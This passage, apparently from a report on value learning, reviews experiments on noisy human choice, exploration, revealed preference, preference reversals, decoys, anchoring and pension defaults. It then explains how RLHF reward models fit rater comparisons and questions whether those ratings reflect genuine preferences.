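Wang and Wilson give an example of a factor that the observer failed to record. A man usually goes to his favourite of two restaurants, but goes to the other if he sees a former partner walking into his favourite. He follows a definite rule, but his choices will look somewhat random to a scientist who records only where he ate and not who else was there.

To find out how much of the noise in the Horizon Task is of this sort, they gave people every game twice, several minutes apart, with the same instructed plays and the same payoffs. Suppose a participant picks the lower-paying machine in a quarter of such games. If she is reacting to the payoffs in a fixed way, she will make the same choice both times. If she is choosing by chance, her two choices will differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%.

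The participants fell between these extremes. From a fitted model, Wang and Wilson estimated that at least 14% of the variability in random exploration was a deterministic response to what people saw on the screen, which the standard model had left out. The random share was therefore at most 86%, and it could be lower because the test detects only factors that are the same on both occasions. An ex who is at the restaurant on one evening but not the other would still count as noise.

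### Imprecise calculation

A person can also know what she wants and try to get as much of it as possible, but miscalculate how to do so. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a series of tilted patterns, each a clue to the right answer, and had to combine the clues. Nearly all the departures from the ideal answer fitted a model in which each step of the calculation added noise, which built up over the series. Noise in seeing a pattern or pressing a key did not explain the results well. By repeating identical trials, the experimenters found that about two thirds of the noise in the calculation was random. The remaining third was systematic error, which came from calculating in a consistently wrong way.

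The rare reversals between £30 and £10 gambles also suggest that the noise arises during the calculation. If people computed exact values and then added noise, the noise would sometimes overturn the obvious answer too. Sanborn and colleagues prefer the explanation that a person's way of turning money and odds into value varies a little between occasions. Every version ranks the £30 gamble higher, so the person rarely gets that choice wrong, but different versions rank harder pairs differently.

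In *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, Findling and colleagues (2019) studied people choosing between options whose payoffs drifted over time. In their best model, the learning itself was noisy. Suppose someone expects 50 points from a machine, receives 80 and means to move her estimate halfway, to 65. She might end up at 60 or 70 instead, and larger surprises bring larger errors. Findling and colleagues concluded that in most of the choices that looked like exploration, people were picking the option they thought was best, using estimates that this noise had made slightly wrong.

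Their conclusion is compatible with Wilson's. A fixed amount of imprecision can't explain why people choose more variably when six choices remain than when only one does, so some of the noise in the Horizon Task seems to serve exploration. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that, in one of its three conditions, people chose more variably than in the others but learned more precisely. A single β would have combined these opposite changes into one number.

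Noise in learning also violates the noisy-optimal model's assumption that errors on different occasions are independent, because a wrong estimate affects every later choice until new experience corrects it.

### Drawn to the unexplored

Slot machines are a poor guide to exploration in everyday life, where it can take several steps to reach anything new. Fox, Dan and Loewenstein (2023), in *On the computational principles underlying human exploration*, asked 418 people to explore a maze of rooms that contained no rewards. Each participant passed through the starting room 20 times. It had two doors, one of which led to a room with more exits. People who only counted how often they had used each door would split their choices evenly, while people who cared about what lay beyond would favour the door that led to more exits.

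On average, people chose that side 54% of the time, rising to 57% when the two rooms had six exits and one, and falling to 51% when they had four and three. The effect was modest, and only some participants showed it. In the six-and-one maze, those who tended not to repeat their last choice in the larger room chose that side 61% of the time, while the rest did not differ reliably from chance. Still, an observer who ran IRL on these records would infer that people found one door more rewarding, even though there was nothing to win in the maze.

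Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added monetary rewards in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Their 57 participants had to reach a goal five times in a network of 61 images. Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each could find only one. Partway along the route, one action led into a region of 50 images with random connections and no reward. People who had found the 2-franc goal kept going into this region, and their searches got no shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some who had found the 4-franc goal also went in, although they had nothing better to look for. They had not simply lost their way, since at least 75% of participants could later draw each link on the path to the goal.

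A model in which novelty is itself rewarding explained these choices better than models based on surprise or on gaining information. This makes exploring harder to distinguish from wanting. In the game with options A and B, the person tries B as a means to money and drops it if it pays nothing. But if novelty attracts people for its own sake, an observer who infers that they like the random region is partly right. Modirshanechi and colleagues nevertheless describe the behaviour as overexploring, and suggest that it may help to explain why people overuse social media, which few people would want an AI system to encourage.

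### Thresholds and memories

Some choices look noisy only because the observer assumes the wrong rule. In *Humans forage for reward in reinforcement learning tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2024) paid 258 people two cents for each ace they drew from two decks, whose shares of aces changed over time. If people estimate the value of both decks and compare them, as standard learning models assume, they should switch most often when the decks are about equally good. An animal looking for food may simply stay in one place until it gets too poor and then try elsewhere. A person who did this would switch most often when both decks were bad.

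People behaved more like the foraging animal, even though simulated players who compared the decks earned more. They switched less when the decks were rich, and on a combined measure their behaviour was about half as far from simulations of the threshold rule as from simulations of comparison (1.34 against 2.75).

The softmax depends only on differences in value, so it can't represent this threshold rule. Suppose the two decks are equally good. If both pay out 90% of the time, a threshold player who happens to start on the left stays there, and the observer infers a strong preference for the left deck. If both pay out 10% of the time, she keeps switching, and the observer infers that she is indifferent.

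People's memories contain further structure. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people, who picked repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. The best conventional model, which keeps a running estimate for each option and adds a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. A neural network with a free-form memory of past choices and rewards predicted 68.3%. (Guessing would give 25%.)

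Eckstein and colleagues then replaced parts of the conventional model with small neural networks, one at a time, to see which part was at fault. Letting the model learn any rule for updating its estimates barely raised accuracy, to 60.8%. Letting the value of one option affect learning about another raised it to 65.4%. Adding a richer memory of past rewards and actions closed the gap. Among other habits, people tried all four options in turn about twice as often as the simulated learner with the flexible update rule did. The conventional model treats such behaviour as noise, which lowers the fitted β.

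The choice of learning model matters even when the softmax stays the same. Ferguson, Fyshe and White (2025), in *Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms*, fitted three such models to data from 204 people. A model that adjusts its own learning rates fitted best for 88% of participants when payoffs were stable, but for only 59% when they drifted. When the chosen model misdescribes how a person learns, the error shows up in the fitted β.

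### Watching someone who is still learning

People in all these experiments change their behaviour as they learn, whereas most value learning assumes that a person follows a fixed policy. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) worked out what an observer could gain by dropping this assumption.

For each candidate reward function, their observer replays everything that has happened to the person so far and calculates what she would now think each action was worth if that function were hers. The softmax turns these estimates into probabilities for her next action. After each attempt, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each candidate as usual, and the process repeats.

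A simplified version of their first example shows why this can help. A machine has two buttons and gives out an apple or a banana at random, whichever button is pressed. An expert knows this, so she presses either one, and the observer learns nothing about her taste in fruit. A beginner doesn't know it. She presses the left button and gets an apple. Next time she will lean towards the left button if she prefers apples and towards the right if she prefers bananas. Suppose the chance that she presses left again is 73% in the first case and 27% in the second. If she does press left again, the observer's probability that she prefers apples rises from 50% to 73%. The observer can learn this because she wrongly believes that the choice of button matters.

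Giles and Chan then simulated people moving around a five-by-five grid with two rewarding squares, each worth between 0 and 4, which makes 25 possible reward functions. With β = 2, a learner could give the observer more information than a noisy expert with the same β, but with β = 10 the expert gave more. On small, randomly generated problems, a single attempt by a learner was less informative than one by an expert. Over many attempts the learner revealed more, because she also showed how she reacts to worse outcomes, while the expert kept demonstrating the same near-best behaviour.

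The observer has to know that it is watching a learner. When it assumed a learner was an expert, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. Assuming an expert was a learner was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. For one typical learner, the observer still assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the rules it could assume. These results come from simulations in which the learners were programs and the observer knew the correct β. Giles and Chan did not test people, whose true reward functions are unknown.

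Other methods make different assumptions about how people improve. Jacq and colleagues (2019) assume that later actions are better than earlier ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) objects that people make mistakes as they learn and sometimes get worse for a while. Its method looks for the reward function under which the observed changes in policy are closest to steps of gradient ascent. This treats learning as steady improvement, which is also a strong assumption to make about a person.

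*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) proves that an observer can estimate the payoff of every slot machine by watching a single player who explores at first and later settles down. The player's choices show roughly how much worse the other machines are than the best one, because she gives up quickly on a terrible machine and keeps returning to one that is nearly as good as the best. An expert who always plays the best machine shows only which one is best. The paper points out that Russell's original description of IRL in 1998 involved a demonstrator who was still improving.

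Researchers who collect demonstrations often let people practise before they start recording. Giles and Chan's results support this when the observer assumes the person is an expert, because that observer did worst on a learner's earliest attempts. But for one of the learning rules they simulated, the earliest attempts were also the most informative, because a change in behaviour is easier to trace to a particular experience when the person has had only a few. Leaving practice rounds unrecorded therefore loses data that a better human model could have used.

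## What experiments show about inferring preferences from choices

An observer can use a record of someone's choices to predict what she will do next or to infer what she wants, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, if an employee always accepts whichever pension plan her employer has already ticked on the form, anyone who knows this can predict her plan at every firm she joins without knowing how much she wants to save.

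In experiments, people are fairly predictable, but the same person's choices can suggest different preferences depending on how the options are presented. This is a problem for the noisy-optimal model, which assumes a stable reward function.

### Revealed preference

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before IRL. In 1938 Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences by choices, without referring to anything in the person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes his aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and adds that most economists have not followed him that far. But they kept his method, which they call revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for less, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

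The method can expose contradictions. Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and cake, and prices change between two weeks:

| | Coffee | Cake | What she buys | What it costs | What the other week's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 coffees, 2 cakes | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 2 coffees, 4 cakes | £10 | £8 |

In week 1, a shopper bought a coffee-heavy basket although a cake-heavy one would have left her with £2 to spend on more of both, so she seems to prefer the coffee-heavy basket. In week 2, she bought the cake-heavy basket although the coffee-heavy one would have left her with money to spare. No reward function that rises with the amount of coffee and cake can explain both purchases.

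The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions in chains of any length. Suppose her purchases reveal that she likes A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and so on down to Z. She violates GARP if she buys Z when A was strictly cheaper. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain why the test needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, a function that gives every basket the same value would fit any purchases, much as a reward of zero fits any behaviour in IRL.

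It is easy to see that someone who maximises such a function will satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing function exists that the shopper could have been maximising. To find one, the analyst looks for a value $u_t$ for each basket $x_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, roughly what an extra pound was worth to her in week $t$, such that for every pair of weeks

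$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the list of prices in week $t$. The last term is the extra cost of the other basket at that week's prices. In the coffee example, the other basket is always £2 cheaper, so the inequalities become $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

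The engineer Vikram Krishnamurthy treats this procedure as a form of IRL. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), his main example is a radar whose operator might be an adversary. The observer wants to know whether the radar is maximising anything before trying to work out what, a check that most IRL methods skip. Afriat's method gives a vaguer answer because it makes so few assumptions. It yields a set of functions, any of which still fits after an increasing transformation such as squaring positive values. The observer can therefore learn that a shopper prefers one basket to another but not by how much, whereas the noisy-optimal model infers a scale from how often the shopper errs.

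### How consistent people are

Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over many decisions, so economists measure how far they fall short. The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, the largest fraction of each budget that the analyst can count without finding a contradiction. In the coffee example, the contradiction disappears once the analyst treats each £10 budget as £8, because the shopper could then only just have afforded the other basket. Her score is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

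Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from her. If the prices kept alternating, he could buy each basket for £8 in the week it was cheap and sell it to her for £10 in the week she wanted it. He would make £4 on every £20 she spent.

In the best-known large test, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided points between a blue and a red account by picking a place on a line, whose slope set how many blue points they gave up for each red point. A computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the participant a euro for every four points earned in that round.

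The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated people who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659. About 23% of the participants had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold that some economists treat as close enough to perfect. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 over 50 decisions. So people's choices are far from random when they face a clear problem of this kind, and modelling them as maximising something with occasional errors is a reasonable first approximation.

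A high score doesn't show that the choices were good for the person who made them. Choi and colleagues give the example of someone who puts every point in the same account each time, say the red one. She scores a perfect 1 because her choices maximise her red points. But suppose the line lets her have either 100 blue points or 50 red ones. If she chooses red, she takes an even chance of 50 when she could have had an even chance of 100. It is hard to think of a reason to want that, and 29 participants did something close to it.

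To catch such cases, the experimenters relied on the two accounts being equally likely to pay out, which meant that swapping the colours should not matter to anyone who cares about money. They added a mirror image of each decision to the person's record, with the colours swapped, and tested the 50 decisions together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This test works only because the experimenters already knew what participants ought to want. Someone observing everyday choices doesn't know this and so can't construct the mirrored decisions. For example, a shopper's choices can satisfy GARP for decades even if she wrongly believes that brown eggs are healthier than white ones.

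There is some evidence that people who choose more consistently also do better. In the Dutch sample, households had 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the consistency score of the person who handled the finances, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for income, education and several other factors. They interpret the score as a measure of a general ability to make decisions.

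More recent evidence suggests that the ability is less general. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained two years of purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China and ran an experiment much like the Dutch one with 1,055 of its regular customers. How consistently customers bought meat and vegetables did not correlate with how consistently they divided tokens between two accounts. In a further experiment with 302 customers, however, consistency was moderately correlated across decisions about risk, sharing money with others and food.

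Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random and that they varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Some of this variation may not be error, because a family that eats more stew in winter will look inconsistent to an analyst who assumes that its tastes stay fixed for 24 months. Still, an AI system that estimated a person's rationality parameter β from one kind of decision would have little reason to use the same value for another.

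### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

GARP tests usually keep the form of the question fixed. The results that are hardest to reconcile with a stable reward function come from experiments that change the form but keep the options the same.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets worth about the same on average, and to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Of 173 participants, 127 gave the long shot the higher price every time they had chosen the safer bet. Hardly anyone consistently did the reverse.

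The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists who reported preference reversals had been careless. They designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. In one of their pairs of bets, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both had an expected value of about $3.85. With no real money at stake, people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. When Grether and Plott paid people according to their answers, this rose to 70%. People who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 13% of the time.

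The imbalance between 70% and 13% matters because random errors alone should produce reversals in both directions. The noisy-optimal model can describe a person who is unsure which of two bets she prefers, but not one who reliably favours one bet when choosing and the other when naming a price.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, investigated what causes the imbalance. One possibility was that people's preferences form a cycle, so that someone prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. Another was that people think differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. When asked to price a bet, they may start from the top prize and adjust downwards too little, which inflates the price of the long shot most.

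The researchers measured each bet's value in two ways: by asking people for it directly, using a procedure that rewarded honest answers, and by inferring it from repeated choices between the bet and various sure amounts. Direct pricing produced the usual strong preference reversals. When the values were inferred from choices, the reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. People also priced all the bets higher than their choices implied. Each method gave consistent answers, and the inconsistency appeared only when the researchers compared the two.

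A value-learning system that pools different kinds of evidence would misread such a person. Suppose she chooses the safer bet 88% of the time and prices the long shot higher 88% of the time. At β = 1, the choices imply a reward gap of 2 in favour of the safer bet, and the prices imply a gap of 2 the other way. If the system has equal numbers of choices and prices, its estimate of the gap is zero. It would then model her as indifferent and answering at random, even though she is consistent within each task.

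Some economists reply that such anomalies fade with experience. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) note that this study reduced reversals, but did so by replacing individual pricing with markets in which several people traded. In an experiment reported in 2003, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with 23% of ordinary visitors.

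Experience probably helps where people face the same decision many times and soon see the result, as the commuter does with her route. It can't help much with choosing a pension, a career or a house. A market can also bring people's stated prices closer together without showing which price was right for each person, because someone who learns what others will pay may be learning about the market and not about her own preferences.

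### Preferences that go round in circles

Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Any reward function implies transitivity because it ranks options by a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard argument that people's preferences should be transitive. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has then paid 30 cents to end up with the stamp she started with, and the dealer can repeat the swaps.

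In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce such circles in the laboratory. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by one in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He showed the odds as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people choosing between neighbours to ignore the small difference in odds and pick the bigger prize. When they chose between the two ends of the series, he expected them to notice the difference and pick the better odds.

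In "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969), Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices are transitive. Because people's choices vary, he used a probabilistic condition. If someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they should pick A over C at least half the time. Anyone who follows the noisy-optimal model satisfies this condition. Tversky tested 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most inclined to choose intransitively, and showed them each pair of options 20 times. Most of the eight violated the condition.

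Later studies found weaker evidence of intransitive preferences. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that only one of the eight participants had violated the condition by more than chance could explain. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober repeated the experiment with 18 new participants and updated prizes. Nearly all of them chose as if they had a transitive ranking at any given moment, though that ranking may change from one moment to the next. Loomes and Pogrebna likewise found that most people's underlying preferences between bets and sure amounts were transitive after allowing for noise.

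Circular preferences are weaker evidence against a stable reward function than preference reversals, because random variation in choices accounts for most apparent cases. Real circular preferences may still exist in a few people, or for options designed to provoke them.

### The effect of other options

Suppose a diner is choosing between a three-star restaurant five minutes away and a five-star one 25 minutes away. Adding a four-star restaurant 35 minutes away should not affect the choice, because it is worse than the five-star one on both counts. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto gave 153 students choices of this kind among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and televisions. They reported that adding a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other, tended to increase the share of students who chose the option that beat it.

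No version of the softmax with fixed rewards can raise an existing option's share when a decoy is added, because a new option can only take probability away from the others. If two restaurants have equal rewards and the decoy's reward is lower by 2, then at β = 1 the share of each original restaurant falls from 50% to 47%. The red-bus repairs correct how much each option loses, but they don't allow any option to gain. Any random-utility model with fixed tastes has the same limitation, since a person who picks the option with the highest total value won't switch from one old option to another when a new one is added.

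The decoy effect is much less dependable than its fame suggests. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options instead of reading numbers such as star ratings. The same year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it gave a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people have no strong preference already and notice that the decoy is worse. Their reply is a fair defence of the effect's existence, but it also means that an observer can often ignore decoys when people choose between familiar options, though not when they compare tables of numbers on a shopping site.

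Context has a larger effect when people learn what options are worth from experience. Molinaro and Collins, in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment with 800 people. Participants first learned about symbols in fixed pairs. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one gave 10 points 25% of the time. In another, the odds were the same but the prize was 1 point. Participants then chose between the worse symbol from the 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time.

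One explanation is that people rescale each outcome to the range available in its pair. Both prizes then count as 1 and the symbols' learned values become 0.25 and 0.75, so the inferior symbol looks better. Molinaro and Collins prefer another explanation, in which people get an internal reward, on top of the points, for picking the best option available. Their model was the best fit for more participants than any other model, though only for about a third of them.

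The two explanations differ on whether the 42% reflects a mistake. If rescaling has distorted people's memory of how much each symbol pays, they would presumably want to be corrected. If they value having made the right choice, the reward is real, but they earned it during the learning phase, and it gives them no reason to pick the inferior symbol now. An observer who fits a softmax at β = 1 will conclude that people value the symbol worth 0.75 at 0.32 more than the symbol worth 2.5.

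According to the fitted model, participants who also saw what the other symbol would have paid gave more weight to the internal reward, as did those who studied one pair at a time. Both conditions make it easier to learn which symbol is best in its pair. So when people apply experience from one context in another, that experience can strengthen an anomaly.

### Prices from a random number

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment that suggests people may not have a stable value to report. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, noted whether they would pay it, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard,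 while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

The students nevertheless ranked related products sensibly. Nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that the first price is partly accidental but later prices are consistent with it. GARP can't detect this kind of accident, because if a random number doubles the value a person places on every product, her choices among the products remain consistent.

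Later experiments found much smaller effects or none. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers had very little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) used a large sample and found that first mentioning an obviously random price had no effect on the price people wanted for a bottle of wine.

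The difference between $16 and $56 is therefore a poor measure of how far a random number can move someone's valuations. Numbers that might be informative, such as a recommended retail price, have more influence, but a person who responds to them may be sensibly inferring quality. Anchoring is a reason to be careful when inferring preferences from the prices people state for unfamiliar things, but it doesn't show that they lack preferences between familiar things such as coffee and tea.

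### The pension form

The evidence from defaults is harder to dismiss because the stakes are large and the setting is real. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had changed the default in its pension plan. Employees had previously needed to fill in a form to join, but new employees now joined automatically unless they filled in a form to leave. Of those hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up.

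When a company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, the default put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Most of those who joined this way kept both the contribution rate and the fund, which few employees had chosen when they had to choose for themselves. Some of them would probably have saved more under the old rules. The plan's terms were otherwise the same, so an observer who applied the noisy-optimal model to each group would infer that people hired a few months apart had different preferences about retirement.

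A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons from many settings and found that defaults had a strong average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, although the size varied widely. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues accounted for employees who change jobs, withdraw their savings or would have joined their pension plan later anyway. They estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6% of income in the long run. This weakens the case for automatic enrolment as a savings policy, but we still can't infer employees' preferences from their enrolment, because their choices depended on the employer's default.

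Several explanations fit the data, and each implies something different about what the employees wanted. They may have taken the default as the company's advice. Filling in the form may have taken enough effort that keeping the default could be the best choice for someone who was nearly indifferent. Or they may have meant to change the default and never got round to it, a case that a later section treats as an inference problem.

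Economists have tried to recover preferences from data like this without settling on an explanation for the choices. The best-known attempt is Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). It separates the options in a decision from the *ancillary conditions*, such as the default or the order of the list, which can affect what a person chooses but which the analyst judges irrelevant to how good the options are. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

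Suppose an employee could save 0%, 3% or 10% of her pay. She keeps the default when it is 0% or 3%, but when it is 10% she fills in the form to switch to 3%. She never chooses 10%, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks both 0% and 3% above it. The rule doesn't rank 0% against 3%, because which one she chooses depends on the default. An AI system that followed the rule would not enrol her at 10%, but would need some other basis for deciding between 0% and 3%.

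Using this rule is more honest than picking one frame and calling the choice made in it her true preference, but the rule is least informative where framing has the greatest effect, which is where an observer most needs guidance. People also often reverse their choices between similar gambles even when nothing has changed, so a rule that requires someone *never* to choose an option will rank very little unless the analyst allows for errors, which again requires a human model. And a person can make the same choice under every framing and still be mistaken. The shopper with the false belief about eggs will buy brown ones wherever they are on the shelf. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, but this evidence has to come from something other than the choices themselves.

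### Predicting choices on a large scale

Researchers who only want to predict behaviour can avoid most of these difficulties by including the frame in the model. For example, if the default option affects choices, the model can take it as an input. With enough data, this works well.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles for a 2021 paper, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Earlier datasets had at most a few hundred pairs. The team trained neural networks on the choices under different restrictions, to see which of the usual assumptions made predictions less accurate. One restriction, which the noisy-optimal model shares, was that a gamble's value can't depend on the gamble it is paired with. With this much data, networks without that restriction predicted choices better.

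Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that did nearly as well as the best network. In it, people have two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities, and the pair of gambles in front of them determines how much they use each. This is an advance in describing how people choose between gambles, but anyone who wants a reward function from it has to decide which way of valuing money, or which mixture of the two, represents what the person wants.

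In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had built for those experiments. It also predicted well when Binz and colleagues changed a task's cover story or structure.

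Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of how people think. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task descriptions and found that Centaur could still predict many of the choices, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in past responses. For example, someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row will often press it again, and a model can learn this without any information about what the key does. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make a whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour differed from that of real participants. Predicting a person's next choice from her actual history is easier, because each prediction is based on her real choices rather than the model's own earlier ones.

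Even a version of Centaur that overcame all of these objections would face Christiano's easy goal inference problem, in which perfect predictions of a person's choices are not enough to determine what the person wants. The model might correctly predict that an employee will keep whichever pension contribution rate her form starts with, 0% or 3%. Her employer could not use it to work out which default would be better for her without an assumption about which of those two choices she would be right to make.

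## What ratings of AI outputs show about preferences

To find out what people want from a language model, developers pay them to compare its responses. These raters' choices can depend on how they are asked, as choices between bets do. A rater may also have no preference until asked for one. Few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should reply to "Hello", for example, whereas people choosing a pension presumably want some amount of money in retirement.

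### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has four steps.

1. Developers train a language model to imitate examples of good responses.
2. The model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give any response a score.
4. They train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after step 1.

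Step 3 uses the noisy-optimal model. Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to fit the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The *loss* for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, and training tries to make the average loss small. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 if the picked response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Raters see only a tiny share of the responses a model could write, so the reward model has to generalise to the rest, and it can also generalise rater habits that have nothing to do with quality.

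Raheja and Pochhi give the ideal result of step 4. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model after step 1, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\lambda).$$

This formula has the same form as Ortega and Braun's for a person who limits how much they think to save effort. At λ = 0.1, raising a response's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds against any other response by 2.7, so small errors in the reward model can matter. An alternative method, *direct preference optimisation*, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

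Models in 2026 also get reward from sources other than human comparisons. *Rubricon* (2026) reports training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 health prompts, with another language model marking each response against an automatically written checklist. Human experts wrote the checklists for the final test, so people still decided what counted as a good answer. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that human preference data may matter less as developers turn to tasks with checkable answers and to feedback from AI, but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. It is unclear how much human comparisons contributed to the leading models of 2026. Developers who switch to AI judges still face the question of what human ratings mean, because they check those judges by how well they agree with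 people.

### One greeting, three scores

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Many had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that raters of AI outputs sometimes do the same. They place ratings on a spectrum according to how much each one reveals about what the rater wants. *Non-attitudes*, the answers of people with no view, reveal nothing. *Constructed preferences* reveal a little, because the rater forms them on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. *Genuine preferences* reveal the most. (A rating can also be a *measurement artefact*, for instance because the rater misread the task.)

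To tell these apart, they propose asking about the same item again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a rater's answers on related items. If the rater has a genuine preference, the answers should be mostly consistent across all four checks.

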